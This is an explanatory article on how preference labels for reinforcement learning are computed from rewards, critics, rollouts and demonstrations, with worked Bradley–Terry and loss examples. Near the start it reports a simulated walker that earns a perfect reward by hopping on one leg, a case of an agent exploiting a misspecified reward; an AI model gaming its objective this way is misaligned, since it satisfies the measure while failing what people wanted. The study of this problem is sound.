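# Preferences computed from rewards as a substitute for human feedback in reinforcement learning

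## What is a preference label made without a person?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good rule. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the rule with human judgements. A person compares two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns from a few hundred or a few thousand such picks. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* traces learning from human preferences to domains where a reward is hard to design, and gives the example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish.

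Collecting preferences from people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a program choose the better of two behaviours. The program compares them using a reward, or an estimate of the reward still to come. The result is a computed label, whereas a human label comes from a person who compared the two behaviours. Both have the same format ("A beats B"), but they can disagree about the same pair.

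### One pair of clips, two labels

Take a simulated robot with a torso and two legs that moves in a flat, two-dimensional world. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the documentation page for a widely used version of this robot, gives its reward at each time step:

$$r = 1 + \text{forward speed} - 0.001 \times (\text{sum of squared torques})$$

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright, which means keeping the torso between 0.8 and 2.0 metres high and tilted no more than one radian. A time step lasts 0.008 seconds, so a one-second clip has 125 steps.

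In a hypothetical clip A, the robot hops on one leg at 2.0 metres per second and drags the other. In clip B, it walks on both legs at 1.8 metres per second. If the squared torques add up to 2 at every step of both clips, clip A collects 125 × (1 + 2.0 − 0.002) = 374.75 and clip B collects 125 × (1 + 1.8 − 0.002) = 349.75. A program that compares total rewards labels A the winner by 25 points, but a person who wants a robot that walks properly picks B. The reward formula has no term for gait, and the torque penalty could not have reversed the program's label, because each of the six torques lies between −1 and 1, which caps the penalty at 0.75 over the whole clip.

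The numbers here are invented, but the one-legged gait comes from a real experiment. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a similar walker from another set of benchmark tasks on its hand-written reward, and it achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg. They then judged pairs of one-second clips themselves, and after 200 comparisons the robot walked on both legs. This was a demonstration by people who knew exactly what they wanted, not a controlled study of human judgement, but it shows that a robot can get a perfect score without walking acceptably.

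### The quantities a program can compare

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, defines most of the standard vocabulary used here. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. The walker's agent receives 17 numbers for the height of the torso, the angles of the body parts, and their velocities. (Strictly, this is an observation because it omits the robot's horizontal position, but the literature often writes "state" for both.) An action is what the agent does next, here a choice of six torques. A policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. A trajectory, or episode, is a full run of states and actions, and a segment is a short stretch of one, such as a one-second clip.

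The task reward is the reward that the environment or its designer supplies, not one that an algorithm later learns. The return is the sum of rewards over a segment or an episode. Algorithms often discount the return by multiplying each reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is reduced to about 37% of its original value.

Three further quantities concern the future:

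$$V^{\pi}(s) = \text{expected return from state } s \text{ when the agent follows } \pi$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \text{expected return from taking action } a \text{ in } s \text{ and following } \pi \text{ afterwards}$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

V is the value of the state, Q is the Q-value of the action, and A is the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If a state has a value of 300, bending the left knee with a Q-value of 306 has an advantage of 6, and another action with a Q-value of 290 has an advantage of −10.

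A segment's return is calculated from rewards already received, but a Q-value is a forecast that can't be observed directly, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots, adjusts the critic's estimate for a state and action towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It then adjusts the policy to favour actions with high estimates, while a bonus for randomness encourages varied actions.

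A program can generate a preference label by comparing either the summed task reward of two segments or the critic's Q-values for two actions in the same state. Researchers call a program that compares summed rewards a scripted teacher.

### From a score to a probability

A person who compares two nearly equal clips will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. The usual way to describe this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring an option a logistic function of the difference in score. For two segments with returns $R_A$ and $R_B$:

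$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R_A}}{e^{\beta R_A} + e^{\beta R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. The constant β sets how reliably the higher score wins. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based algorithms, calls it the rationality constant. At β = 0 both options are equally likely to win, and as β approaches infinity the chance that the higher score wins approaches 1.

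The gap between the two walking clips is 25 points. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 2.5, and the model gives a 92% chance that A wins. A hard label would record only that A won, while a soft label would keep the probabilities, 0.92 for A and 0.08 for B. With β = 1 the same gap gives odds of about 72 billion to one. No human judge is that reliable, so β has to suit the scale of the reward. Even a well-chosen β doesn't account for the steady rate at which raters make mistakes however obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

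### Two ways of learning from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry formula turns scores into probabilities of winning. It also works in reverse, and this gives the older way of learning from comparisons. The algorithm starts with a neural network that assigns a reward to each state and action, sums its output over each segment, and puts the sums into the formula in place of the returns. It then adjusts the network until the predicted probabilities fit the labels, by minimising

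$$-\sum \big[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are 1 and 0 if A won, and 0 and 1 if B won. Suppose an untrained network gives both walking clips the same total. The predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. A human label for B then pushes up the predicted reward of the two-legged steps and pushes down that of the hopping. The fitted network is a reward model, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can.

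A reward model can also score behaviour that nobody has labelled, so Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They kept collecting labels throughout training because a model fitted only to early behaviour predicts rewards poorly for what the agent does later. Updating the reward model creates a problem for algorithms that reuse stored experience, because the stored rewards come from earlier versions of the model. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues dealt with this by recomputing the rewards for all stored experience each time the model changed.

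The other way skips the reward model. A direct preference loss treats the policy's own probabilities as the scores. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, write it for a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$ in the same state:

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)^{\alpha}}{\pi(a^+ \mid s)^{\alpha} + \pi(a^- \mid s)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid s)$$

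Suppose an agent on a grid moves left with probability 0.2 and up with probability 0.6, and a label prefers left. With α = 1, the formula gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the loss is 1.39. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5 for left and 0.3 for up, the loss falls to 0.47. The same formula applies to whole trajectories, with the product of the action probabilities replacing the single probability. The best-known related method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. DPO compares the policy's probabilities with those of a frozen earlier model, to keep the policy close to that model.

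When a reward model overfits its labels, the policy trained on it learns the error too. DPO has no reward model to overfit, but its loss tends to produce nearly deterministic policies, which is bad for an agent that still has to explore. Khorasani and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping the randomness that SAC encourages.

Neither loss has a variable for who made the label, so both work the same way on a program's labels as on a person's.

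### Why make comparisons from a reward one already has?

On its face the exercise is roundabout. Anyone who can compute the label has the reward, and could train the agent on that.

Researchers compute labels from rewards partly to make testing practical. The contractors who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. The learning curves in PEBBLE average ten runs, some with 1,400 comparisons per run. At the contractors' pace, one such curve would take between 12 and 19 hours of labelling and cover one setting of one algorithm on one task. A scripted teacher, which generates labels from a known reward, answers immediately. Researchers can also hide that reward from the agent and afterwards measure how much of it the agent collected. They can't do this with a human teacher, because nobody can observe a person's reward function. Lee and colleagues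 divide the collected reward by the return of an agent trained on the reward itself, so a score of 1 means that the agent trained on comparisons did equally well. They also warn that a teacher who never errs is unrealistic, and their benchmark adds deliberate mistakes.

A different reason is to train on rewards and human comparisons together. A designer might have a reward for speed and a small set of human judgements about gait. Fitting a reward model to the judgements and adding it to the speed reward means deciding how many points of one are worth a point of the other. Khorasani and colleagues go the other way with their algorithm, Dual-Feedback Actor. It turns the reward signal into comparisons by way of Q-values, after which both kinds of feedback go through one loss. (The question of relative weight does not vanish, of course. It comes back as the question of how many computed pairs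 to mix in.)

The same algorithm could supplement human labels where there are too few. Khorasani and colleagues present computed pairs as useful when direct human feedback is "unavailable or insufficient", but their experiments do not mix the two sources, so this use is still a proposal in their paper. In the simulated robot tasks, every label came from Q-values, and in a small grid task, the annotators were simulated. They leave larger tasks with real people for future work.

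The last reason is convenience. SAC's usual update moves the policy towards actions the critic scores highly, so the size of the critic's estimates matters as well as their order. A pairwise loss with hard labels uses the critic only to rank two actions, and needs only a probability for each from the policy. That can suit a policy whose training code already takes pairs, as in language-model work built on DPO.

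### Two senses of "substitute"

Human labels give an algorithm input in the form it needs, and they also contain information about what people want. A computed label can provide input in the same form without containing that information.

In the walking example, the program's label for clip A has no faults as training input. The reward model fits it, the loss falls, the policy improves by the measure in use, and the robot learns to hop. But the label is wrong about what the person wanted. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the program computes each one from the reward and the pair of clips, so the labels omit whatever the reward omits about people's wishes. If the designer happens to write a reward that captures those wishes, the labels will be right, but only because the designer supplied that knowledge.

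Computed labels need a reward to start from, so they are easiest to obtain for tasks where people's judgements are least needed. Christiano and colleagues distinguish tasks with a known reward, where a researcher can score the agent, from tasks with no reward function, and remark that their method is practically useful for the latter.

The two claims also need different evidence. If an agent trained on computed labels collects as much reward as one trained directly on the reward, the labels worked as training input. That result doesn't show whether anybody would approve of the agent's behaviour, which has to be tested by comparing the program's labels with people's or by showing people what the agent does. Agreement between the program's labels and people's, in turn, would not show that an algorithm learns well from either.

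Researchers cannot predict scores with human labels by applying a standard discount to scores with computed ones. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that the baseline methods did better with scripted teachers than with people on some easy tasks. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one baseline did much worse with the scripted teacher than with people. An algorithm's success with computed labels is not evidence that the labels capture what people want, and an algorithm may still learn poorly from labels that do.

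## How are the labels computed?

To compute a preference label, a program scores two options and compares the scores. Methods differ mainly in where the score comes from. Some run new simulations, some add up rewards the agent has already received, and some use a critic's forecast. When there is no reward, a program can score behaviour by how far it gets along the path of a demonstration.

### Trying both actions in a simulator

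The most direct way to find out which of two actions is better is to try both. The program sets a simulator to some state, takes the first action, lets the current policy choose every later action up to a time limit, and adds up the rewards. This is called a rollout. Chance usually affects the outcome, so the program repeats the rollout several times and averages the totals, which gives an estimate of the action's Q-value under that policy. It then does the same for the second action.

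Lagoudakis and Parr trained policies from rollouts in 2003. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) describes their method, which tries every action in a sample of states to find the best action and the bad ones, then trains a classifier to pick good actions. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) adapted the method to learn from preferences, and *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gave a fuller account.

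One of their test tasks is a cart that has to balance a pole. The agent pushes left, pushes right or does nothing, and receives a reward of 1 for every tenth of a second that the pole stays above the horizontal. Suppose the program picks a state in which the pole is nearly upright and runs 20 rollouts for each action. The average returns come out as follows, each with a standard error of about 8:

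- push right: 140
- do nothing: 136
- push left: 55

The gap of 4 between pushing right and doing nothing could easily be luck, so the program issues no label for that pair. Pushing right beats pushing left by 85, and doing nothing beats it by 81. These gaps are far too large to be luck, so the program records both preferences. Fürnkranz and colleagues issue a label only when a statistical test finds the difference significant, and they tried significance thresholds of 2.5%, 5% and 10%.

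The older method looks for a single action that is significantly better than all the others, and here it would discard the state. This happens more often as the number of actions grows. With nine strengths of push in the pole task, the older method got a training example from 27% of the sampled states, while the pairwise method got at least one label from 78%. Nine actions make 36 pairs, and the pairwise method could label about 20 of them per state on average. In a second task, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, it could label about 10 of the 36.

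Trying all the actions in a state also uses rollouts efficiently, because each set of rollouts can be used in several comparisons. Trying five actions in one state takes five sets of rollouts and gives up to ten pairs, whereas comparing two random actions in each of five states takes ten sets and gives at most five pairs.

Such a label is valid only for the policy used to complete the rollouts. For example, pushing right may be the better action only if the policy can catch the pole afterwards. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore compute labels with a random policy, train a new policy on them, and repeat the process with the new policy for up to ten rounds.

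The method takes a lot of computation. With 100 states, nine actions and 100 rollouts per action (all within the tested range), one round takes 90,000 rollouts of up to 1,500 steps each. It also needs a simulator that can return to the same state repeatedly, 900 times per state in this example, which isn't feasible with a real robot. The approach is still used where such a simulator exists, as in games. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) uses score gains from a shared game state to supervise the choice of action.

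Rollouts can even produce labels without a numerical reward. In a simulation of chemotherapy, Fürnkranz and colleagues had to compare courses of treatment by tumour size, toxicity and survival. Earlier work on the same simulation had combined these into one reward, with −60 for the patient's death, a number they call arbitrary. Their own rule has no such number:

- If the patient survives one course and dies in the other, the first wins.
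- If the patient dies in both, the two are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one course wins when it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and better on one of them.

A course with peak toxicity 2.0 and final tumour size 0.5 beats one with 2.4 and 0.9 because it is lower on both measures. It is worse on toxicity but better on tumour size than a course with 1.5 and 1.1, so that pair gets no label. To compare two doses in the same state, the program counts how often each one wins and applies a sign test, which needs only the counts. This method avoids assigning a numerical value to death, but people still wrote the rule, and it leaves the hardest choices, those that trade toxicity against tumour size, unlabelled.

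### Adding up the reward in two clips

A scripted teacher needs no new simulation, because it compares the summed task reward of two recorded segments of equal length. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues write the basic version as

$$y = \begin{cases} (1,0) & \text{if } \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t^A > \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t^B \\ (0,1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where H is the number of steps, (1,0) means that A won and (0,1) means that B won. In an exact tie, this formula hands the win to B simply because B comes second.

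The benchmark's deliberate flaws come in five kinds, and the program goes through them in a fixed order. It first discards the pair if neither segment is any good:

$$\max\Big(\sum_t r_t^A, \sum_t r_t^B\Big) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$$

It then declares a tie, with the label (0.5, 0.5), if the totals are close:

$$\Big|\sum_t r_t^A - \sum_t r_t^B\Big| < \delta_{\text{equal}}$$

If the pair survives both checks, the program draws a winner at random, with the Bradley–Terry probability

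$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^B\big)}$$

Last, it flips the label with probability ε, to imitate a slip of the finger.

The γ in this formula works the opposite way from ordinary discounting. Its exponent is H − t, so the last step has full weight and earlier steps count for less, as they would for a viewer who mostly remembers the end of a clip. With γ = 0.9, the last 22 steps of a 125-step clip carry about 90% of the total weight.

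Suppose segment A has the rewards 4, 3, 1, 1 and segment B has 1, 1, 2, 4. A's total is 9 and B's is 8. Lee and colleagues change one setting at a time and leave the others at their perfect values, which gives these labels:

| Version | Setting changed | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | none (β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0) | A wins |
| Random choice | β = 1 | A wins with probability 0.73 |
| Mistakes | ε = 0.1 | A wins with probability 0.90 |
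| Skipped pairs | δ_skip = 10 | no label |
| Ties | δ_equal = 2 | 0.5 for each |
| Short-sightedness | γ = 0.9 | B wins |

The two δ values are chosen for this example, and the other settings come from the benchmark. In the last row, the weights for the four steps are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. B's final step raises its weighted total to 7.34, above A's 7.25, so B is preferred.

Random choice produces wrong labels mainly on pairs with close totals, while the mistakes version makes them equally likely on every pair. The two settings can be combined. If A wins with probability 0.73 at β = 1, adding mistakes with ε = 0.1 lowers that to 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.68. Only a tie produces a soft label. Otherwise, each version records a hard label after its draw, so the learning algorithm never receives the probability itself.

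Researchers also have to decide how to choose the pairs that the program labels. The simplest method is to draw segments at random from the agent's past experience. Another is to draw a larger batch and keep the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are most uncertain, for instance those where several copies of the model give different predictions. The choice matters less when a program can easily label more pairs, but researchers still limit the number of labels because the experiment is meant to show how an algorithm would perform with human feedback.

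Lee and colleagues say that each flaw on its own may not match real human behaviour exactly, but others have adopted the program. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used the mistakes version to test a method for filtering out bad labels, with error rates as high as 30% in one comparison. All the versions start from the same reward, so they imitate a person who wants exactly what the reward measures but is sometimes careless.

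### Comparing two actions with a critic

Summed rewards can't settle which of two actions is better in a given state, because the agent took only one of them there. A critic can fill the gap with an estimate. Khorasani and colleagues use this in Dual-Feedback Actor, which builds its pairs from the replay buffer, a store of the agent's past states, actions and rewards. For each pair, the program does the following:

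1. It draws a state *s* from the buffer, with the action *a* that the agent took there.
2. It finds the most similar other state in the buffer, *s′*, and takes the action *a′* stored with it.
3. It uses the critic to estimate Q(s, a) and Q(s, a′), both in the first state.
4. It marks the action with the higher estimate as preferred and the other as rejected.

Suppose the state consists of a pole's angle and angular velocity, and the program draws the state (0.10, 0.50), where the agent pushed with force 0.3. The buffer also holds (0.12, 0.46) with a push of 0.7 and (0.10, 0.70) with a push of −0.2. These states are about 0.04 and 0.20 away from the first, so the program takes the push of 0.7 from the nearer one for comparison. The critic estimates 41.0 for a push of 0.3 in the first state and 41.6 for a push of 0.7. The program therefore labels 0.7 as preferred to 0.3 in the first state,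 and training makes the policy more likely to choose 0.7 there.

The agent never pushed with 0.7 in that exact state, so there is no reward to check the label against. The outcome of the 0.7 push in the neighbouring state affects the label only indirectly, through the critic's training. Checking the label directly would require running the simulator again, which this method avoids.

Using an action from the nearest state probably keeps the comparison sensible, because the agent chose that action in a very similar state, whereas a random action might be absurd. But the program measures similarity by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and those numbers can have different units. In the walker's 17-number state, a difference of 0.5 radians per second in one joint would count as much as a difference of 0.5 metres in the torso's height, although the torso's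 whole permitted range is only 1.2 metres. Rescaling the numbers first would change which state counts as nearest, and so which actions the program compares.

Khorasani and colleagues generate 256 new pairs at every training step and search a buffer of 20,000 entries for each one, which means computing about five million distances per step. Training on one task took 8 hours, compared with 6.5 for SAC, and they list the search among the method's limitations. The benefit is that the labels are always new, so pairs that the critic ranked wrongly early in training don't stay in a dataset. However, the policy has already learned from those pairs by the time the critic improves.

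The paper's formula for the loss on these computed pairs omits the exponent α, apparently by mistake, since the text beside it says that α scales the loss and the settings for the six simulated tasks give α values between 0.2 and 0.4. The paper's theorem about recovering SAC's policy assumes Bradley–Terry probabilities on uniformly drawn pairs, but the procedure produces only hard labels, on pairs that depend on what is in the buffer.

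### Advantages, and two clips with the same return

For two actions in the same state, it makes no difference whether a program compares Q-values or advantages, because the state's value cancels:

$$A(s,a) - A(s,a') = \big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] - \big[Q(s,a') - V(s)\big] = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this difference to define the probability of a label for two actions:

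$$P(a \succ a' \mid s) = \Phi\big(A(s,a) - A(s,a')\big)$$

Φ turns a difference into a probability and is usually the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. If one action has an advantage of 6 and the other has an advantage of −10, the difference is 16. A logistic function with β = 0.1 then gives the first action an 83% chance of being preferred.

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on labels of this general kind. It learns many tasks at once so that it can perform a new task after reading a few comparisons from it, with no further training. The network reads either pairs of actions, each pair proposed for a particular state, or pairs of whole trajectories, with the better one in each pair labeled. In their experiments, a program can compute these labels from a reward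 and the Bradley–Terry model, using the relative quality of the actions or the total return of the trajectories. Dong and colleagues call the method reward-free because the network never receives the reward, although the program that labels its data does.

The difference between returns and advantages matters when a scripted teacher compares segments that start or end in different places. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which an agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two segments of two steps each both have a return of −2. A teacher that compares returns has no basis for preferring either, even though one segment is a perfect route and the other is a bad mistake.

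The numbers show how bad. Say the agent starts each segment five steps from the goal, so the best return it can still get is −5. In the good segment, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away. In the bad one, it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away. Knox and colleagues measure the loss with regret, which is the best return available at the start minus the reward received and the best return still available at the end:

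$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{return of segment} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

V* is the value of a state for an agent that acts perfectly from then on. The two segments come out as follows:

- good segment: −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0
- bad segment: −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

The bad segment wastes the two steps it takes and two more to undo them. Each wrong step has an advantage of −2 compared with perfect play, and each right step has an advantage of 0. Regret is the negative sum of the advantages, so it is 4 for the bad segment and 0 for the good one. A Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 gives the good segment a 50% chance of being preferred if it compares returns and a 98% chance if it compares regret.

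Comparing returns and comparing regret give the same answer if both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and the environment is deterministic. Rollouts to the end of an episode therefore avoid most of the disagreement. The two scores can still disagree on one-second clips from the middle of an episode, because a clip's return leaves out the later rewards that the agent's actions in the clip lead to.

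When outcomes depend partly on chance, the formula above can count bad luck as regret. For example, a correct step that happens to end on a slippery patch would get positive regret. Knox and colleagues avoid this by defining each step's regret as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which depends on the action chosen and not on its actual outcome.

V* and Q* are expected returns under an optimal policy. In a small grid, a program can calculate them exactly, but anyone who has them can already pick the best action in each state and doesn't need labels to train a policy. On harder tasks, the program has to use an estimate, such as a critic's prediction of the current policy's return. Errors in the estimate then carry over to the labels. Labels computed this way also compare the agent's behaviour with its own average, which may be poor.

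### Measuring progress against a demonstration

Many robot tasks have no reward, or give one only when the robot finishes. In the second case, two clips from the middle of the task usually both total zero, so a scripted teacher can't rank them. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, compute labels from demonstrations instead. They record 500 attempts by a robot policy that succeeds about 40% of the time and score each one by how far it gets along the path of an expert demonstration.

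The program treats every image in a demonstration as a subgoal. A separate, pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the closeness of the robot's view at time *t* to demonstration image *j* is

$$P_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda \lVert o_t - \tilde{o}_j \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two match exactly and approaches 0 as they differ more. The constant λ sets how quickly closeness falls. The program then works out how well the robot has covered the subgoals, in order:

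$$C_{t,j} = \max\big\{C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\big\}$$

The robot gets credit for subgoal *j* if it had already covered *j*, or if it has covered the previous subgoal and is now close to *j*. The score at time *t* is the robot's coverage of the second-to-last image multiplied by its closeness to the last image.

For example, a demonstration might have three images: reaching for a cup, gripping it and lifting it. A robot that matches them in turn with closeness 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gets a score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.68. If the robot skips the grip and raises an empty hand, its closeness to the second image might be only 0.1. The score would then be 0.09, even if the last image still matched just as well.

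This score measures how far the robot has got since the start of the attempt, so a program can't compare clips by adding it up, as it does with rewards. Suppose that in clip X the robot is nearly finished and hardly moves. The score is 0.80 just before the clip and 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 during it. Just before clip Y the score is 0.10, and during it the scores are 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.80. The totals are 3.21 for X and 2.15 for Y, so the program would prefer X even though the robot makes more progress in Y.

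X wins because the sum counts old progress again at every step. The 0.80 that the robot had earned before clip X began goes into the total four times and accounts for 3.20 of the 3.21 points. Even within a clip, a gain on the first step counts four times and a gain on the last step only once. Luu and colleagues fix this by taking the difference between each score and the one before it:

$$r_t = \hat{r}_t - \hat{r}_{t-1}$$

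When these differences are added up, all the scores in the middle cancel, leaving the score at the end of the clip minus the score just before it began. X now gets 0.81 − 0.80 = 0.01 and Y gets 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so Y is preferred.

The score can fall, although Luu and colleagues describe it as one that never does. In their formula, only the coverage part is guaranteed not to fall. If the robot moves away from the final position, its closeness to the last image drops, and so does the score. This doesn't harm the labels, because a clip in which the robot undoes its work then gets a negative total, as it should.

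The fix raised the trained robots' success rate on the simplest task, lifting an object, from 32% with raw scores to 97% with differences. But when Luu and colleagues applied it to dynamic time warping, an older way of matching two sequences that run at different speeds, the success rate fell on three of the five tasks. They think this is because the older method doesn't reliably track whether the robot has covered all the subgoals, which makes its scores a poor basis for ranking clips.

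The program scores each clip against several demonstrations and keeps the highest score, because people often do the same task in different ways. A robot that grips a cup by the handle shouldn't lose points because a demonstrator held it by the rim. Each clip is scored separately, so an attempt can follow one demonstration at first and another later without a penalty. In tests on two of the tasks, the benefit levelled off after 10 to 20 demonstrations.

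Finally, the program discards pairs whose totals are too close to label, keeping only those that differ by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it keeps the pair X and Y, whose totals differ by 0.69. A clip Z, in which the score rises from 0.30 to 0.60, differs from Y by only 0.40, so the program drops that pair even though Y made more than twice as much progress as Z.

A higher threshold makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Luu and colleagues compared the remaining labels with labels computed from the benchmark's own reward. At a threshold of 0.95, the two sets agreed almost perfectly, but so few pairs remained that the trained policy did much worse. The best results came at 0.6, which is a demanding threshold for a score that runs from 0 to 1, though they call it moderate. At that threshold, the policy learns mostly from pairs in which one clip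 covers much of the task and the other covers little.

Unlike the scripted teacher, this method uses information from people about the task, because the demonstrations show one or more ways of doing it properly. That information is limited to what the images show and the order of events. Luu and colleagues warn that the scores may be wrong when something blocks the camera's view, or when a robot has to move backwards to make progress. For example, a robot that puts a part down so that it can pick it up at a better angle would lose points for putting it down, even though that step is useful.

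## What is lost when a reward becomes a comparison?

A hard label doesn't record how far apart the two scores are. In the walking example, clip A won by 25 points, but it would have received the same label if it had won by a hundredth of a point.

A comparison omits how much better one option is than another, but often the agent needs only the order. If a program ranks actions by their true Q-values under the best possible policy, and the agent can choose separately in every state, then the agent only has to take the top-ranked action in each state. The size of the gap matters when the agent should keep some randomness in its choices, when it must make the same choice in several situations, or when the scores depend on luck.

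### A case where the margins survive

SAC keeps some randomness on purpose. It looks for the policy that maximises the return plus λ times the entropy, a measure of how random the choices are. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a loss on comparisons can lead to exactly this policy. Their theorem uses the soft Q-value Q*, the highest expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses that the agent can get after taking an action. It assumes the following:

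- A label prefers action *a* to action *b* with the Bradley–Terry probability $P^*(a \succ b \mid s) = \sigma\big(\beta[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)]\big)$, where σ is the logistic function.
- The pairs come uniformly from all ordered pairs of actions.
- The policy is a table with a separate, non-zero probability for each action in each state.

The loss in a state with |𝒜| actions is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|^2}\sum_{a,b} P^*(a \succ b \mid s)\, \log \sigma\big(\alpha[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s)]\big)$$

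and it has a single minimum, at

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{(\beta/\alpha)\, Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{(\beta/\alpha)\, Q^*(s,a')}}$$

This is the policy that SAC looks for when λ = α/β.

If three actions have Q-values of 1, 0.5 and 0, with β = 1 and α = 0.5, the exponents are 2, 1 and 0, and their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising α to 1 makes the policy's probabilities more even, at about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

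The proof is easiest to follow one pair at a time. For any two actions, the loss compares the probability that the label prefers the first with the probability that the policy predicts, and it is lowest when the two are equal. They are equal when

$$\alpha[\log \pi(a) - \log \pi(b)] = \beta[Q^*(a) - Q^*(b)]$$

A policy satisfies this for every pair if log π(a) equals (β/α)Q*(a) plus a constant. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, only one constant is possible, so there is only one such policy.

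Khorasani and colleagues give a longer derivation. They set the derivative of the loss to zero, which gives one equation per action, each a sum over all the other actions, and conclude that every pair must match individually. With three or more actions, that step doesn't follow as printed because it drops the terms for the remaining actions, but the pairwise argument gives the same result.

The pairwise argument also holds without uniform sampling. A policy that is best for every pair is best for any mix of pairs, as long as the comparisons link all the actions. Khorasani and colleagues say they assumed uniform pairs to simplify the analysis, and suggest reweighting pairs by frequency. Reweighting would matter for a policy that can't match all the probabilities, or for labels that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

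The Q-values do not have to be optimal either. If the labels are based on the critic's current estimates, minimising the loss gives exactly the policy update that SAC would make with that critic.

### Hard labels have no stopping point

Dual-Feedback Actor falls outside this theorem because its labels are hard. Khorasani and colleagues don't work out what this does to the minimum, but a short derivation from their loss shows that there isn't one. With hard labels, each pair contributes

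$$-\log \sigma\big(\alpha[\log \pi(\text{winner}) - \log \pi(\text{loser})]\big)$$

This is always above zero, and it always shrinks when the gap between the two log-probabilities widens. Any policy that gives every action some probability can therefore be beaten by another with wider gaps. Here is the average loss per pair for the three actions above, with α = 0.5:

| Probabilities of the three actions | Loss with soft labels | Loss with hard labels |
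|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.636 | 0.420 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.002 | 0.797 | 0.150 |
| 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 1.132 | 0.055 |

With soft labels, the loss is lowest in the second row and then rises, because a very confident policy incurs a large loss on the share of each label that goes to the weaker action. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling towards zero as all the probability moves to the top action. Hard labels preserve the order of the actions but not the margins between them, so Q-values of 1, 0.99 and 0 would produce the same labels as 1,000, 1 and 0.

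Labels that record only a winner can still preserve the margins if the program draws each winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The second action then beats the first 38% of the time, and over many draws the average loss equals the one in the soft column. The margins are lost when the program always picks the stronger action as the winner.

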